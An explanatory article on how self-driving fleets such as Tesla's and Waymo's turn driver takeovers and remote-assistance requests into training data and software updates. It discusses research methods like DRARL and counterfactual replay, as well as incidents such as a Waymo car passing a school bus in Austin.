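# How autonomous vehicle fleets turn human takeovers into shared model updates

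## Takeovers, remote assistance and the model that all cars share

Companies train self-driving software on recorded driving, including moments when people step in. When a person takes the wheel, or answers a driverless car's request for help, the company can store the event, work out what went wrong and train the next version of the software on it. The company then sends that version to every car in the fleet.

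In August 2023 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, live-streamed a 45-minute drive through Palo Alto in a car running v12 of the company's Full Self-Driving software (FSD), which customers did not yet have. About twenty minutes in, the car was stopped at a red light in the lane for going straight. 404 Media reported that when the separate left-turn signal changed to a green arrow, the car began to move forward, towards the cars turning in front of it. Musk braked. He told viewers that the fix was to "feed the network a bunch more video of traffic lights", especially of left turns with their own signal, according to Vice's *Elon Musk Stops Self-Driving Tesla From Lurching Into Intersection In Demo*. Electrek noted that someone else in the car said this version had "a slight regression with traffic lights", meaning that an update had made the fault worse.

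In September 2024, with v12 in customers' hands, press reports collected in the OECD's *Tesla FSD v12 Faces Repeated Safety-Critical Failures and Human Interventions* (2024) still described cars running red lights, and said a human had to intervene once every 13 miles. In April 2026 Tesla released v14.3.1. Its release notes, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.7* (2026), list better handling of complex intersections with "compound lights" and attribute the improvement to training on hard examples from the Tesla fleet. The notes don't link the improvement to Musk's drive, which took place more than two and a half years earlier. But the process is the one he described, in which people correct cars on particular roads and the behaviour later changes in cars whose owners never encountered the fault.

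### Who steps in, and from where

Musk's intervention was a takeover, in which a human in the vehicle takes control from the automated system. Disengagement is a broader term for any end to automated driving, whether the human or the system initiates it, although regulators define it more narrowly for reporting. For *Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?*, Nordhoff and De Winter (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users, who described both kinds. Some drivers switched the system off because they expected it to fail. In other cases the software shut itself off, for instance when it detected that the driver wasn't paying enough attention.

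A car with no driver aboard needs another way to get human help. *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (SAE International, 2021), the standard that defines the levels of driving automation, distinguishes remote assistance from remote driving. In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives information or advice to a driverless vehicle in a situation it cannot manage, and the vehicle continues to do all of the driving. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes or accelerates in real time.

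Barbara Wendling, who chaired the committee responsible for the standard, used an example to distinguish remote driving from remote assistance (SAE International, 2021). A double-parked vehicle blocks the lane, and the only way round it crosses a double yellow line into oncoming traffic. It is remote driving if someone in the operations centre guides the car past using its cameras and a joystick, and remote assistance if that person sends instructions and the car carries out the manoeuvre itself.

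Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, uses the second arrangement. When a car encounters oddly placed construction cones, it may send a remote agent a question about which lane they close, according to Waymo's *Fleet response*. The agent can answer the question, request a particular lane or, in the hardest cases, draw a suggested path. The onboard software still checks that advice against sensor data and may stop the car instead of following it.

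SAE's standard has six levels, but two of them are enough to tell most fleets apart. At Level 2 the software steers, brakes and accelerates while a human driver watches the road and corrects it. FSD (Supervised), the version that Tesla's customers use, belongs there by the company's own account in Tesla's *Article 39*, a submission to European regulators. At Level 4 the system does all of the driving within set conditions, and if something fails it must bring the car to a safe state without human help. (Level 3 lies between them: the system drives, but a person has to be ready to take over on request.)

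The level describes what the maker designed the system to do, not who is in the car. A prototype robotaxi with a safety driver is therefore a Level 4 car under test, even though the safety driver's job looks much like a Tesla owner's. SAE International says it is incorrect to label such a car Level 2.

These cars produce different human signals:

| Vehicle | SAE level | Human signal |
|---|---|---|
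| Owner's car with supervised automation | 2 | Takeovers by ordinary drivers, sometimes with a stated reason |
| Test car with a safety driver | Usually 4, by design intention | Takeovers by a person whose job is to supervise |
| Driverless robotaxi | 4 | Requests for remote assistance and the replies, plus complaints and comments from riders and the public |

Owner takeovers are the most plentiful of these signals and the hardest to interpret. Since spring 2026, Tesla has made owners choose a reason after each one (Preference, Discomfort, Navigation or Critical) or leave a voice note. Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* reported that some owners tap any option just to clear the screen, and put the number of FSD subscribers at nearly half a million. Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin had only about 20 vehicles in June 2026, by Electrek's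 count, so nearly all of Tesla's human feedback must come from supervised cars.

A car called a "robotaxi" may still have someone in the driver's seat or a human supervisor. A month after Tesla's Austin service began, Hetzner (2025), in *‘Elon is gambling’*, cited a near-collision with a train as evidence that the company's robotaxis still needed humans to prevent crashes.

### Where the learning happens

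All this feedback is meant to improve the policy, the learned function that maps what the vehicle senses to what it does. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that runs on production cars in Chongqing, Beijing and Shanghai. It takes in seven camera views and the output of laser scanners, proposes 32 possible paths for the next six seconds, scores them and sends the car along the best one. It repeats this ten times a second, so the car follows only the first stretch of each path before a new plan replaces it.

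The whole model has about 140 million parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets. A company copies these numbers to every vehicle in a fleet, and the shared model is called the fleet model. The cars don't have to be identical. Those in the Chinese study carried one or two laser scanners, and the software converted the readings into a common format.

*How Tesla is ushering in the age of the learning car* (Fehrenbacher, 2015) describes how Tesla's cars sent data to the cloud, where the company used it to train algorithms, which it tested and then included in later software. The article also quotes Elon Musk, who said at the launch of Autopilot in October 2015, "When one car learns something, they all learn it." His words can suggest that each car learns as it drives, but Tesla did the training and the cars received the updated software.

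Publicly described systems still work this way. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company trains "teacher" models that are too large to run in a vehicle, then trains smaller "student" models to imitate them. Waymo installs the student models in its cars. Tesla sends the new version to its cars as an over-the-air update, which downloads through the car's wireless connection.

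An over-the-air update can change how a whole fleet drives without any car learning from its own trips. In a 2023 recall, Tesla changed how FSD Beta decided whether to stop at a yellow light. The new logic weighed the braking required against the time needed to clear the intersection, according to Tesla's *Recall Remedy Description from Vehicle Software Release Notes for 2022.45.10*.

Most driving contributes nothing to training. Musk has said that one in 10,000 miles is useful for training FSD, Teslarati reported. Takeovers interest engineers so much because they offer an easy way to find the rare stretches of road where the model may have been wrong.

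The central pattern has one partial exception. In July 2026 Musk said that Tesla's cars would gradually remember what each owner does and adjust to that owner's preferences. *特斯拉FSD更懂车主了* (赵, 2026) notes that Tesla had not said whether this learning would take place in the car or in the cloud, or when it would ship. The car already remembers an owner's preferred parking position for each destination, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.20.10*, but this is a saved setting, like a seat position, and does not involve retraining the policy.

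### From one event to a new release

Turning a takeover into an update takes five steps. A near miss with a sanitation worker, one of the cases in Ren and colleagues' study, shows what each step involves.

1. The event: a sanitation worker enters the car's path, the car gives too little room and the driver takes over.
2. The record: the car saves 60 seconds of data, half from before the takeover and half from after it. The file holds the sensor readings, the model's planned paths and what the driver did instead.
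3. The diagnosis: the company works out what kind of fault it was, and whether it was a fault at all. Navigation accounted for 35.8% of the issues in these logs, lane changes for 33.5% and obstacle avoidance for 22.3%. Some drivers had intervened too late, and others had no need to intervene.
4. The training: engineers take the model that is already on the road and train it further on selected records, which is called post-training. The researchers used 11,162 takeover segments. For the seconds before a takeover, they replaced the recorded path with a better-scoring one where they could find it, such as the driver's own swerve begun earlier.
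5. The tested release: the new model has to pass its tests before it goes to the fleet. One important kind is the closed-loop test, a simulation in which the model's own actions change what it meets next.

The model's success rate rose from 70.87% to 81.60% on 587 simulated scenes, which the researchers rebuilt from takeover logs they had kept out of training. This is a large gain on hard cases, but the other traffic in the simulation repeated its recorded movements, so it did not react when the new model braked earlier. The study also does not cover the last half of the fifth step. Ren and colleagues say their method makes over-the-air delivery practical, but they report no results from updated cars on the road.

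Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes the same sequence, except that automated systems, riders and local communities pick out the events. Testing may now be the slowest step. Teslarati reports that Musk thinks validation has replaced computing power as the main limit on FSD's progress.

### Copying a driver, or scoring the result

The training step can work in two ways. One is imitation learning, in which the policy learns to reproduce what a human driver did in the same situation. Fortune (2024) described how v12 of FSD replaced the hand-written commands of earlier versions with a single neural network. According to InsideEVs, Musk said during the Palo Alto drive that v12 has no line of code that makes the car stop at a stop sign. Engineers instead give the network recordings of people approaching stop signs. For each recording, the training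 program compares the path the network outputs with the path the human took, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the difference. After enough recordings, the network outputs a path that stops at the sign.

Plain imitation is convenient because it needs no definition of good driving, but it copies whatever is in the recording, including mistakes. If a driver takes over and brakes a second too late, the policy learns to do the same.

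Reinforcement learning doesn't need human examples. The policy tries actions, usually in simulation, and a scoring rule rewards or penalises the outcomes. Training then makes the higher-scoring actions more likely. According to Tesla's notes for v14.3.1, the company improved the handling of small animals by concentrating on harder examples and "adding rewards for better proactive safety". If a simulated cat ran out from between parked cars, for example, a scoring rule might penalise hitting it heavily, an emergency stop lightly, and slowing down early not at all. Over many attempts, the policy would shift towards slowing down early, even if no human driver in the data had ever done so.

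Here the difficulty becomes choosing what to reward, because training doesn't optimize for anything the scoring rule leaves out. One tempting rule scores the policy on how rarely people take over from it. Takeovers are easy to count, and the public already treats the count as a measure of progress. In January 2025, Musk praised crowd-sourced figures in which the highway distance between critical interventions rose from 85 miles on FSD v12.5 to 724 miles on v13.2 (Fortune, 2025).

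Fewer takeovers may not mean safer driving. The Tesla users in Nordhoff and De Winter's interviews also switched off the automation because it embarrassed them, because they were in a hurry, or because they enjoy driving. A driving policy can reduce these takeovers without being any less likely to hit a cyclist. Evidence on takeover training therefore has to show how dangerous driving changed, separately from the number of takeovers.

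## Recording a takeover and working out what went wrong

When a driver takes over, the company learns exactly when the driver stopped accepting what the car was doing, but not why. Before engineers can train on the event, they have to decide whether the car was at fault, when the fault began and what would have happened if the driver had done nothing. Any mistakes they make go into the training data. For example, if they treat a takeover by an impatient driver as evidence that the car drove badly, they may train the whole fleet to drive impatiently.

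### What the car saves

In the production cars that Ren and colleagues studied, the minute of data around each takeover includes the model's plans. These are especially useful for diagnosis. Each plan covers six seconds, so the last one before the driver intervened shows several seconds of planned driving that never took place.

Suppose a driver takes over as a sanitation worker steps into the road. If the car's last plan before the takeover would have taken it within a few centimetres of him, the engineers have good evidence of a fault. If the car was already planning to slow down and give him plenty of room, the driver may just have acted before it did.

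After the researchers removed files with missing sensor data or gaps in the recorded path, they had about 4 million usable frames, or roughly 360 per takeover. Navigation was the most common issue in the raw logs, ahead of lane changes and obstacle avoidance.

These categories describe what the car was doing, not how dangerous it was. In three of the four takeovers that Ren and colleagues illustrate, the car risked hitting something: the sanitation worker, an oncoming vehicle during a right turn at night, and the kerb of a sharply curved ramp. In the fourth, the car failed to take a right turn on its route. That mistake might delay the passengers by two minutes, but it produces the same kind of file as a near miss with a pedestrian.

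### Takeovers without danger

Several of the Tesla users who spoke to Nordhoff and De Winter suspected that they sometimes intervened when the car would have managed. One said that when traffic ahead slowed quickly, they braked manually 80% of the time, although they were "pretty sure it would stop". Another thought the car could probably get through corners safely, but took over because "it doesn't drive like me". Nordhoff and De Winter note that some of these interventions may have been unnecessary, since nobody can tell whether the car would have crashed.

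Other owners switched the software off because it frightened their passengers, or because they thought it was annoying the driver behind. After the US road-safety regulator stepped in, Tesla stopped the software from rolling slowly through stop signs, and some owners who found the full stops the law requires tedious took over at intersections or used the software less. A model would learn to tailgate if it learned from the correction of one owner, who turned Autopilot off in queues to close the gap to the car in front because everyone else was leaving about four feet.

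The interviews also suggest that some faults produce no useful takeover because drivers avoid them. One driver tested every new release on the same roads and, if it behaved badly a few times on one stretch, stopped using it there until the next update. Another always switched Autopilot off before a particular corner where the map was wrong, then switched it back on. In both cases the company would receive fewer recordings of the fault from drivers who knew about it. Nordhoff and De Winter found their interviewees in online Tesla communities, and 91% were men, so the study can't show how common these habits are across the fleet.

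Professional supervisors don't solve the problem. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) reports that only a tiny fraction of disengagements were related to safety in Waymo's test cars, which carried trained operators whose whole job was to watch the road and the software.

A company can look for physical signs of danger in the recordings. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) checked 5,781 takeovers, all at speeds above about 11 km/h, for such signs. In 85 of them (1.5%), the vehicle braked harder than 5 metres per second squared, roughly an emergency stop, within three seconds of the takeover. Another sign was a time to collision below two seconds, meaning that two road users would have hit each other within that time if neither had changed course or speed. This occurred in 142 (3.9%) of the 3,662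 takeovers for which the researchers could calculate it.

The researchers then labelled 749 cases by hand. A vehicle had suddenly cut in ahead of the car in 82 of them, and lane markings were hard to see in 58. Dividing 749 by 5,781 does not give a danger rate, because some of the screening rules select the most extreme 2% of takeovers. Those rules would select about 2% even if every driver had intervened gently on an empty road.

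The physical signs also come from the seconds after the takeover, when the human is driving, so they reflect how well the driver reacted as well as how dangerous the situation was. If an attentive driver sees a cyclist wobble and eases off early, the recording shows only gentle slowing, even if the car would have hit the cyclist. A driver who panics over nothing and stamps on the brake produces a recording that looks dangerous. Physical signs can still help engineers decide what to look at first.

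### Asking the driver for a reason

Tesla asks drivers why they took over, and owners now have to choose a reason from a menu after each takeover. Its release notes for FSD v14.3.2, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.2.9.8* (2026), describe this as a way to help improve the software. Electrek reported that owners had been able to send voice comments since 2023, but that the request for one disappeared after a few seconds if they ignored it. The new menu had no time limit and no dismiss button.

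Tesla went through three designs for its intervention screen in quick succession. The first let drivers choose Preference, Comfort, Critical or Other. Owners pointed out that they had no good way to report a wrong route, so Tesla replaced Other with Navigation. The third design moved the question "Why did you intervene?" lower on the screen and let drivers use other controls before answering (Tesla North, *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design*, 2026).

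The driver's reason for taking over is worth collecting. If a driver taps Navigation because the car missed a turn, engineers don't need to search the recording for a near miss. Drivers can also tell when the route is wrong.

The other answers are harder to use. Discomfort seems right for the owner who was "pretty sure" that the car would stop but braked anyway, although Critical would also be honest if the owner was frightened. Someone who took over to avoid embarrassment in front of a pedestrian could reasonably choose Preference or Discomfort. Now that Other is gone, drivers whose reason doesn't fit have to record a voice note or choose an inaccurate answer. Drivers in a hurry can also double-tap the microphone button, which sends Tesla an empty recording and clears the screen.

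A driver who taps Critical is reporting a belief that the car was about to do something dangerous. Because the driver intervened before finding out, no one can tell from even a careful answer whether that belief was correct. Letting drivers answer later makes the screen less distracting, but some of them will then answer from memory.

Tesla may also have changed when people intervene. The release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* describe an update that keeps the request for a reason and adds a display of the distance travelled without an intervention and the owner's longest streak. Some drivers will want to protect a good streak. That could make the data cleaner by reducing unnecessary takeovers, but it could also lead someone to wait another half second before taking over at a crossing. Either effect would lower the number of takeovers even if the software's driving hadn't changed.

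### Tracing the fault back to its start

Even when the driver had a good reason to intervene, engineers can't treat the takeover as the moment of failure. The car may have been going too fast for several seconds before the driver brakes for a cyclist, and a policy that learns only from the takeover onward can do little to correct the mistake.

In *DRARL* (disengagement-reason-augmented reinforcement learning), Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed an automatic way to find the earlier moment. The researchers, who included staff at Tsinghua University and the ride-hailing company Didi, looked for the first time another road user did something unlike anything in the policy's training, which they call an out-of-distribution event. They treat this event as the start of the reason for the takeover because a policy that has learned by trial and error tends to do well in familiar situations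 and badly in unfamiliar ones.

The method requires a record of the position and speed of every nearby road user in the seconds before the driver intervened. It also requires the policy's training history, which the researchers use to train a second model to predict where a road user will be one second later. People at a crossing may behave in different styles, such as yielding or continuing, so this model first estimates the probability of each style. It then estimates the steering and acceleration that would follow from each style, and uses those to estimate the future position. The overall prediction is the sum over all styles, weighted by probability.

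At each step, the program draws 1,000 possible future positions for every road user from the prediction model and fits a smooth probability distribution to them. If the probability that the road user's actual position belongs to this distribution is below 0.01%, the program marks the movement as out-of-distribution.

The program works back from the takeover to the start of the recording and finds each road user's earliest marked movement. The "reason" for the takeover is that road user's behaviour from the marked movement until the driver intervened. In one example, the reason begins when a pedestrian speeds up instead of giving way as the model predicted. In another, on a street full of parked and moving vehicles, the program picks out the one that overtakes across a double yellow line and cuts back in. If no road user did anything out-of-distribution, the program labels the takeover "casual"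 and discards it.

For the cases it keeps, DRARL builds a simulation that starts when the relevant road user first appears. An exact replay would always contain the same cyclist crossing at the same speed, so the policy might learn to handle only that recording. DRARL therefore varies the scene in one of two ways, chosen at random for each training run. In some runs, the cyclist follows the recording until just before the dash, then moves according to a behaviour model with random noise, so the dash usually doesn't happen. In the others, the cyclist makes the recorded dash and the variation begins afterwards.

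Some runs leave out the cyclist's dash to keep the policy from becoming overcautious. If every cyclist in training shot across the road, the policy could score well by stopping for all of them. The scoring rule rewards speed and progress along the route and penalises collisions. It doesn't penalise the takeover itself, so driving in a way that would please the person who intervened raises the score only if it also improves those measures.

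### How well DRARL works

Zhou and colleagues examined 2,843 disengagements from robotaxi tests in Beijing and Guangzhou. They sorted the critical situations into four types and rebuilt 100 cases of each of two types in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, rather than running the whole method on every disengagement. In one type, a cyclist or pedestrian rushed across the road, and in the other, a car overtook and then cut in sharply.

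The tests for harmless takeovers used no real takeovers. For casual cases, the researchers took 2,400 frames of normal driving and pretended that a driver had intervened at each one. DRARL correctly found no reason for a takeover in 2,221 of them (92.5%). When the researchers assumed that only objects within 20 metres could cause a takeover, the errors fell from 179 to 7. That is a good result for ordinary driving, but real drivers don't intervene at random. Someone who brakes because a pedestrian looks unpredictable has chosen an unusual moment, even if the pedestrian does nothing wrong.

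The fourth type covered faults outside the driving policy, such as an obstacle the perception system missed. To test this, the researchers put rubbish on a simulated road. A separate program that could detect the rubbish acted as the human driver and stopped the car. DRARL found no policy-related reason for the takeover in 568 of 600 frames (94.7%).

The retraining results are more impressive. The researchers trained on fewer than 5% of the cases in each of the two dangerous situations, then tested on all of them. They also included milder versions, in which the cyclist sped up only slightly or the other car moved sideways but stayed in its lane, to see whether the policy had become too cautious. A run passed only if the car neither collided nor got stuck, so the runs not counted as passes or collisions are those in which the car got stuck.

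| Training method | Rushing cyclist or pedestrian: collided / stuck / passed | Sharp cut-in: collided / stuck / passed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact replay of the recording | 45% / 0% / 55% | 42% / 0% / 58% |
| Varied simulation, start of the reason chosen at random | 12% / 39% / 49% | 35% / 15% / 50% |
| DRARL | 0% / 18% / 82% | 6% / 13% / 81% |

Finding the right starting moment clearly helped. The method in the second row differs from DRARL only in choosing that moment at random, and with it the car got stuck in 39% of the runs with a cyclist or pedestrian. Zhou and colleagues also tried four fixed starting points. The policy barely improved when they started from the takeover itself. Starting earlier helped up to a point, but the earliest start wasn't necessarily the best.

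The researchers conclude that DRARL avoids making the policy overly conservative, but the table supports a weaker claim. In the first situation, DRARL got stuck much less often than the random method, but it still got stuck in 18% of runs, while the policy trained on exact replays never did. Getting stuck is much better than hitting a cyclist, but passengers and drivers behind would still consider it a failure. The published figures combine mild and dangerous cases, so they don't show whether the policy got stuck in front of the reckless cyclists or the harmless ones.

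Zhou and colleagues also ran these tests on a separate policy instead of the robotaxis' own software. They trained it in CARLA, on the same map they later used for testing. The results therefore show that recordings from one system can improve another in simulation, but not that DRARL correctly diagnosed why the robotaxis' software had failed in Beijing or Guangzhou.

### Faults with no unusual road user

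DRARL discards a takeover if everyone else on the road behaved as predicted. Zhou and colleagues justify this by citing earlier evidence that most takeovers caused by policy failure involve moving objects, and they say they deliberately limited the work to abnormal behaviour by others. But the program also labels the discarded takeovers as cases in which the policy did not fail, which this limit does not justify.

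The Chinese production data contains clear counterexamples. A car can miss a right turn, or head for the kerb on a curved ramp, without other traffic causing the mistake. If the surrounding traffic behaved normally, DRARL would classify both takeovers as casual. Navigation was the largest category in that dataset, so a fleet that used DRARL as its only filter could discard much of what its drivers were trying to correct. It would probably have discarded Musk's intervention in Palo Alto too, because his car moved towards cars that were behaving predictably, turning left on their green arrow.

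The policy can also fail in familiar situations that involve other people. For example, it may brake too late for a pedestrian who walks across a marked crossing at normal speed, even though her movement passes the test because the training data included thousands of similar pedestrians. The prediction model can establish that her behaviour was familiar, but not that the policy had learned the right response to it.

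DRARL could also make the opposite error. If a truck two lanes away swerved strangely just as the driver took over to stop for coffee, DRARL would identify the truck as the cause of the takeover and build a training scene around it. The 20-metre limit would remove some of these coincidences, but not those close to the car.

Takeovers that DRARL attributes to something other than the policy pose a further problem. In a robotaxi with separate perception and planning software, when the camera system misses some rubbish, it makes sense not to retrain the planner. In the production cars in China, a single model takes in the sensor data and produces the driving plan, so a missed object is a fault in the fleet model even if the part that chooses the path made no mistake with the information it had. Discarding the recording would lose the record of that fault.

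A safer rule would treat cases with no unusual road user as unexplained. Engineers could then compare the last plan with the route, the kerb and the traffic lights before deciding that the driver had no good reason to intervene. DRARL would still be useful for the cases it was built for, in which another road user did something surprising and the policy handled it badly.

### Replaying the scene without the takeover

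Engineers can only estimate what would have happened if the driver had waited. They do this with counterfactual simulation, which restarts the scene at the takeover and lets the driving software continue. Waymo published an unusually detailed account of its method, covering 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators aboard.

Schwall and colleagues begin with the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the operator disengaged the software. They feed the recorded sensor data to the same version of the software and calculate where the car would have gone over the next few seconds. They first check whether the simulated car ever occupies the same space as another road user did in the recording.

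An overlap doesn't prove there would have been a crash, because the other person might have reacted. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a Waymo car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the pavement. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and resumes the original speed. In the replay, the Waymo car keeps slowing, while the vehicle behind follows its recorded path and drives through it. A real driver would probably have slowed down too.

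When Waymo finds such an overlap, it replaces the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how people avoid collisions. In the model, the person responds after a delay, then brakes or swerves within human limits. Waymo based these models on data from real collisions and near-collisions, with different versions for trucks, pedestrians and cyclists. If the simulated road users still touch, Waymo counts the event as a simulated contact and estimates how badly it could have injured someone.

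The cars had 20 real contacts with other road users, including one during a further 65,000 miles with no human driver. Another 27 disengagements led to contact only in simulation, for a total of 47 events. In two of the real contacts, the operator had disengaged beforehand, and the replay showed that the impact would have been moderately worse if the operator had not done so. Waymo moved those two to the simulated group, so the published totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts. Three of the actual contacts and five of the simulated ones were serious enough to set off an airbag in at least one vehicle. Waymo expected no severe or life-threatening injuries from any of the 47.

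More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no simulated contact. If that percentage covers the same miles as the 27 contacts, there must have been more than 27,000 disengagements, or at least one every 226 miles on average. Waymo used the broad meaning of disengagement, but this estimate still suggests how many disengagements engineers may have to sort through to find the few takeovers that prevented a collision.

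Some of the 99.9% of disengagements that led to no contact in replay may still have prevented dangerous driving. A car can run a red light on an empty road, pass a cyclist far too closely, or stop dead on a fast road without a collision. Waymo searches its replays for near misses and other problems, but the published counts cover only contacts.

The results depend heavily on how Waymo assumes other people would react. Its model produces a single response to each situation, while real drivers differ and are sometimes looking at their phones. If the model brakes a little sooner than the actual driver would have, a collision goes uncounted. Waymo can also assume that someone won't react at all. In one simulated event, a car was driving the wrong way in the Waymo car's lane late at night. The researchers judged that the driver was probably impaired or exhausted, so they kept that car on its recorded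 path, and it hit the stationary Waymo car at 29 mph.

Another weakness is that Waymo uses the human model only after it finds an overlap, so it can miss a collision that the takeover prevented. If an operator brakes hard and a startled pedestrian jumps back onto the pavement, the pedestrian still jumps back in the replay, even though the simulated car never brakes. The replay then shows no overlap, and the human model isn't used to estimate what the pedestrian would have done otherwise. Schwall and colleagues describe their simulations as informative but not definitive, and say that better models could change the outcomes.

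When a replay shows a way to improve the car's behaviour, Waymo's engineers use it to develop and test a change. They also add the event to a library of scenarios for testing future versions. The published counts come from the 2019 software because, by the time the paper appeared, Waymo's newer version had been improved using lessons from those same disengagements, and the researchers thought that testing it on them could be misleading.

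Newer public examples apply the method somewhat differently. Waymo has simulated its software in reconstructions of crashes that involved human drivers, but those start from police reports, so there is no takeover to remove. The test scenes that Ren and colleagues rebuilt from takeover logs are closer to the original method. Their simulator can also generate what the cameras and laser scanners would have recorded from the simulated car's position. Waymo's 2020 method reused the original recordings, which match the simulated car's view less well the further the car moves from the path the operator drove.

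The model already on the road passed about 71% of these scenes, which suggests that many of the takeovers didn't prevent a crash. But the figure could be too low or too high, because the other vehicles only repeat their recorded movements. They can run into a car that a real driver would have avoided, or stay clear only because the human in the original recording took over. The published checks cover invalid outputs and collisions with vehicles, obstacles and kerbs, so a car that missed its turn without hitting anything could still pass.

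## What remote-assistance requests can teach the fleet

In a driverless robotaxi, the software determines when to involve a human and sends a question to a remote agent. The company therefore gets a different record than it would from a takeover.

### From question to answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies to describe their remote assistance. Aurora's driverless trucks act on a remote assistant's suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

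Waymo's cars send a request when a situation is ambiguous. Waymo told Senator Markey that a car may request context even when it could confidently proceed without it. The request goes to an available agent certified for that type of question.

The agent sees live video from the car's outside cameras and a 3D picture of what the software has detected, and can rewind the video to see how the scene developed. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. In a more complex case that Waymo describes, one of its cars and a truck were on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't normally use private driveways, but an agent guided this one into a driveway to make room for the truck to pass.

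A remote agent takes a few seconds on average to answer a request, and the software keeps planning in the meantime. Waymo says the car resolves the vast majority of requests before an agent replies. These requests still show where the software was uncertain, but they don't include a human answer.

The car doesn't have to follow a remote agent's advice right away. In one of Waymo's examples, an agent suggested a path that a cyclist was about to enter, and the car waited. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, then rejoined the road when the agent proposed it.

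At Motional, another robotaxi company, the car sends a proposed plan along with its request. The agent approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes in a row to get around a blocked pick-up area. Tesla goes further than either company and allows remote driving as a last resort, at up to 10 mph.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

As of 17 February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote-assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43 vehicles, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest work in two cities in the Philippines.

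The fleet has grown since then. Entrepreneur put it at nearly 4,000 cars after the Fourth of July, and *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026) estimated 4,000 to 4,500 in October. There seems to be no newer public count of agents. If Waymo still had 70 on duty, each would cover about 60 cars. That could be enough if the cars now request help less often, and Waymo told Senator Edward J. Markey that requests per mile had fallen materially. Outsiders can't check this because all seven companies refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help, according to his office's report, *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

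Waymo's median one-way latency, the time a signal takes to travel between car and agent, is about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Markey's staff found averages from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds across the companies that gave figures. They cited research suggesting that a 300-millisecond delay can make remote driving dangerous, but found no research that sets a limit for remote assistance. A quarter-second delay matters a great deal to someone steering a car, but for someone deciding which lane a row of cones closes, the time needed to look and reply matters far more.

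In November 2025 Waymo announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had audited its remote assistance. The auditors spent several days at one site and confirmed that Waymo's policies and practices followed the industry's best-practice guide. Waymo told Senator Markey that it measures agents on correctness and handling time, so it evidently has data on how often they answer correctly, but it published no figure.

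### A label instead of a driven path

A takeover leaves a driven path that imitation learning can copy, but a remote agent's answer contains much less. If the agent replies that cones close the right lane, engineers can label the video with that answer and use it to train software to interpret cones. The label doesn't show how early to slow down or which gap to merge into. Even when the agent draws a path, the software still controls how the car follows it, so no human has demonstrated the driving.

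Engineers would need to do extra work to use such labels in a single model like the one Ren and colleagues studied. For instance, they could lower the score of every candidate path that enters the closed lane.

Requests have a big advantage over takeovers because they include a question. Engineers often have to guess why a driver intervened, but a question such as "Which lane do these cones close?" shows them what the software couldn't work out. The car also usually sends the request while it is stationary or moving slowly, before anything has gone wrong.

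A car requests help only with problems that its software can detect. A driverless car could make the same mistake as Musk's car in Palo Alto because its software matched the green arrow to its own lane with high confidence. It would then have no reason to request help, and there would be no driver to brake. A fleet that learned only from requests would never learn about such a fault.

Waymo says requests aren't designed to help its cars avoid collisions in real time. In Santa Monica, one of its cars braked but still hit a student on foot. A remote agent then called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. Waymo has to find collision-avoidance errors from crashes, complaints, or its own searches of recorded driving.

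### A wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The bus had its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out, so the law required drivers to wait. The car sent a remote-assistance agent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still extended. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. This account is preliminary and comes from the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

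Waymo had already updated its software on 17 November 2025 to try to fix a fault that contributed to cars slowing or stopping for a school bus and then driving on, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). In January the car stopped, and it drove on only after a human gave it the wrong information.

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cited this case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. The doubt is justified, but some kinds of advice are easier for a car to reject than others. If an agent draws a path through a cyclist, the car's sensors can show that the path is unsafe. Here the car asked because it needed help telling whether the signals were active, so it had much less evidence for overruling the answer.

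Markey's staff also asked whether the agent had a US driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered old information. The agent worked in Novi, Michigan, so overseas staffing doesn't explain the error. A typical delay of 150 milliseconds doesn't explain it either, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove away.

The error could harm training because the stored record gives "No" as the answer for pictures of a bus with its stop arms extended. If engineers trained on that record without checking it, the fleet would get worse at recognising what the car had asked about. Waymo says it decertifies agents immediately for mistakes and retrains them before they return to work, but someone also has to correct the label.

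### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about a third of San Francisco, as Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Traffic lights started going dark around noon. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes also requested confirmation from a remote agent that it was safe to cross. Waymo introduced this check as a precaution in its early days, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

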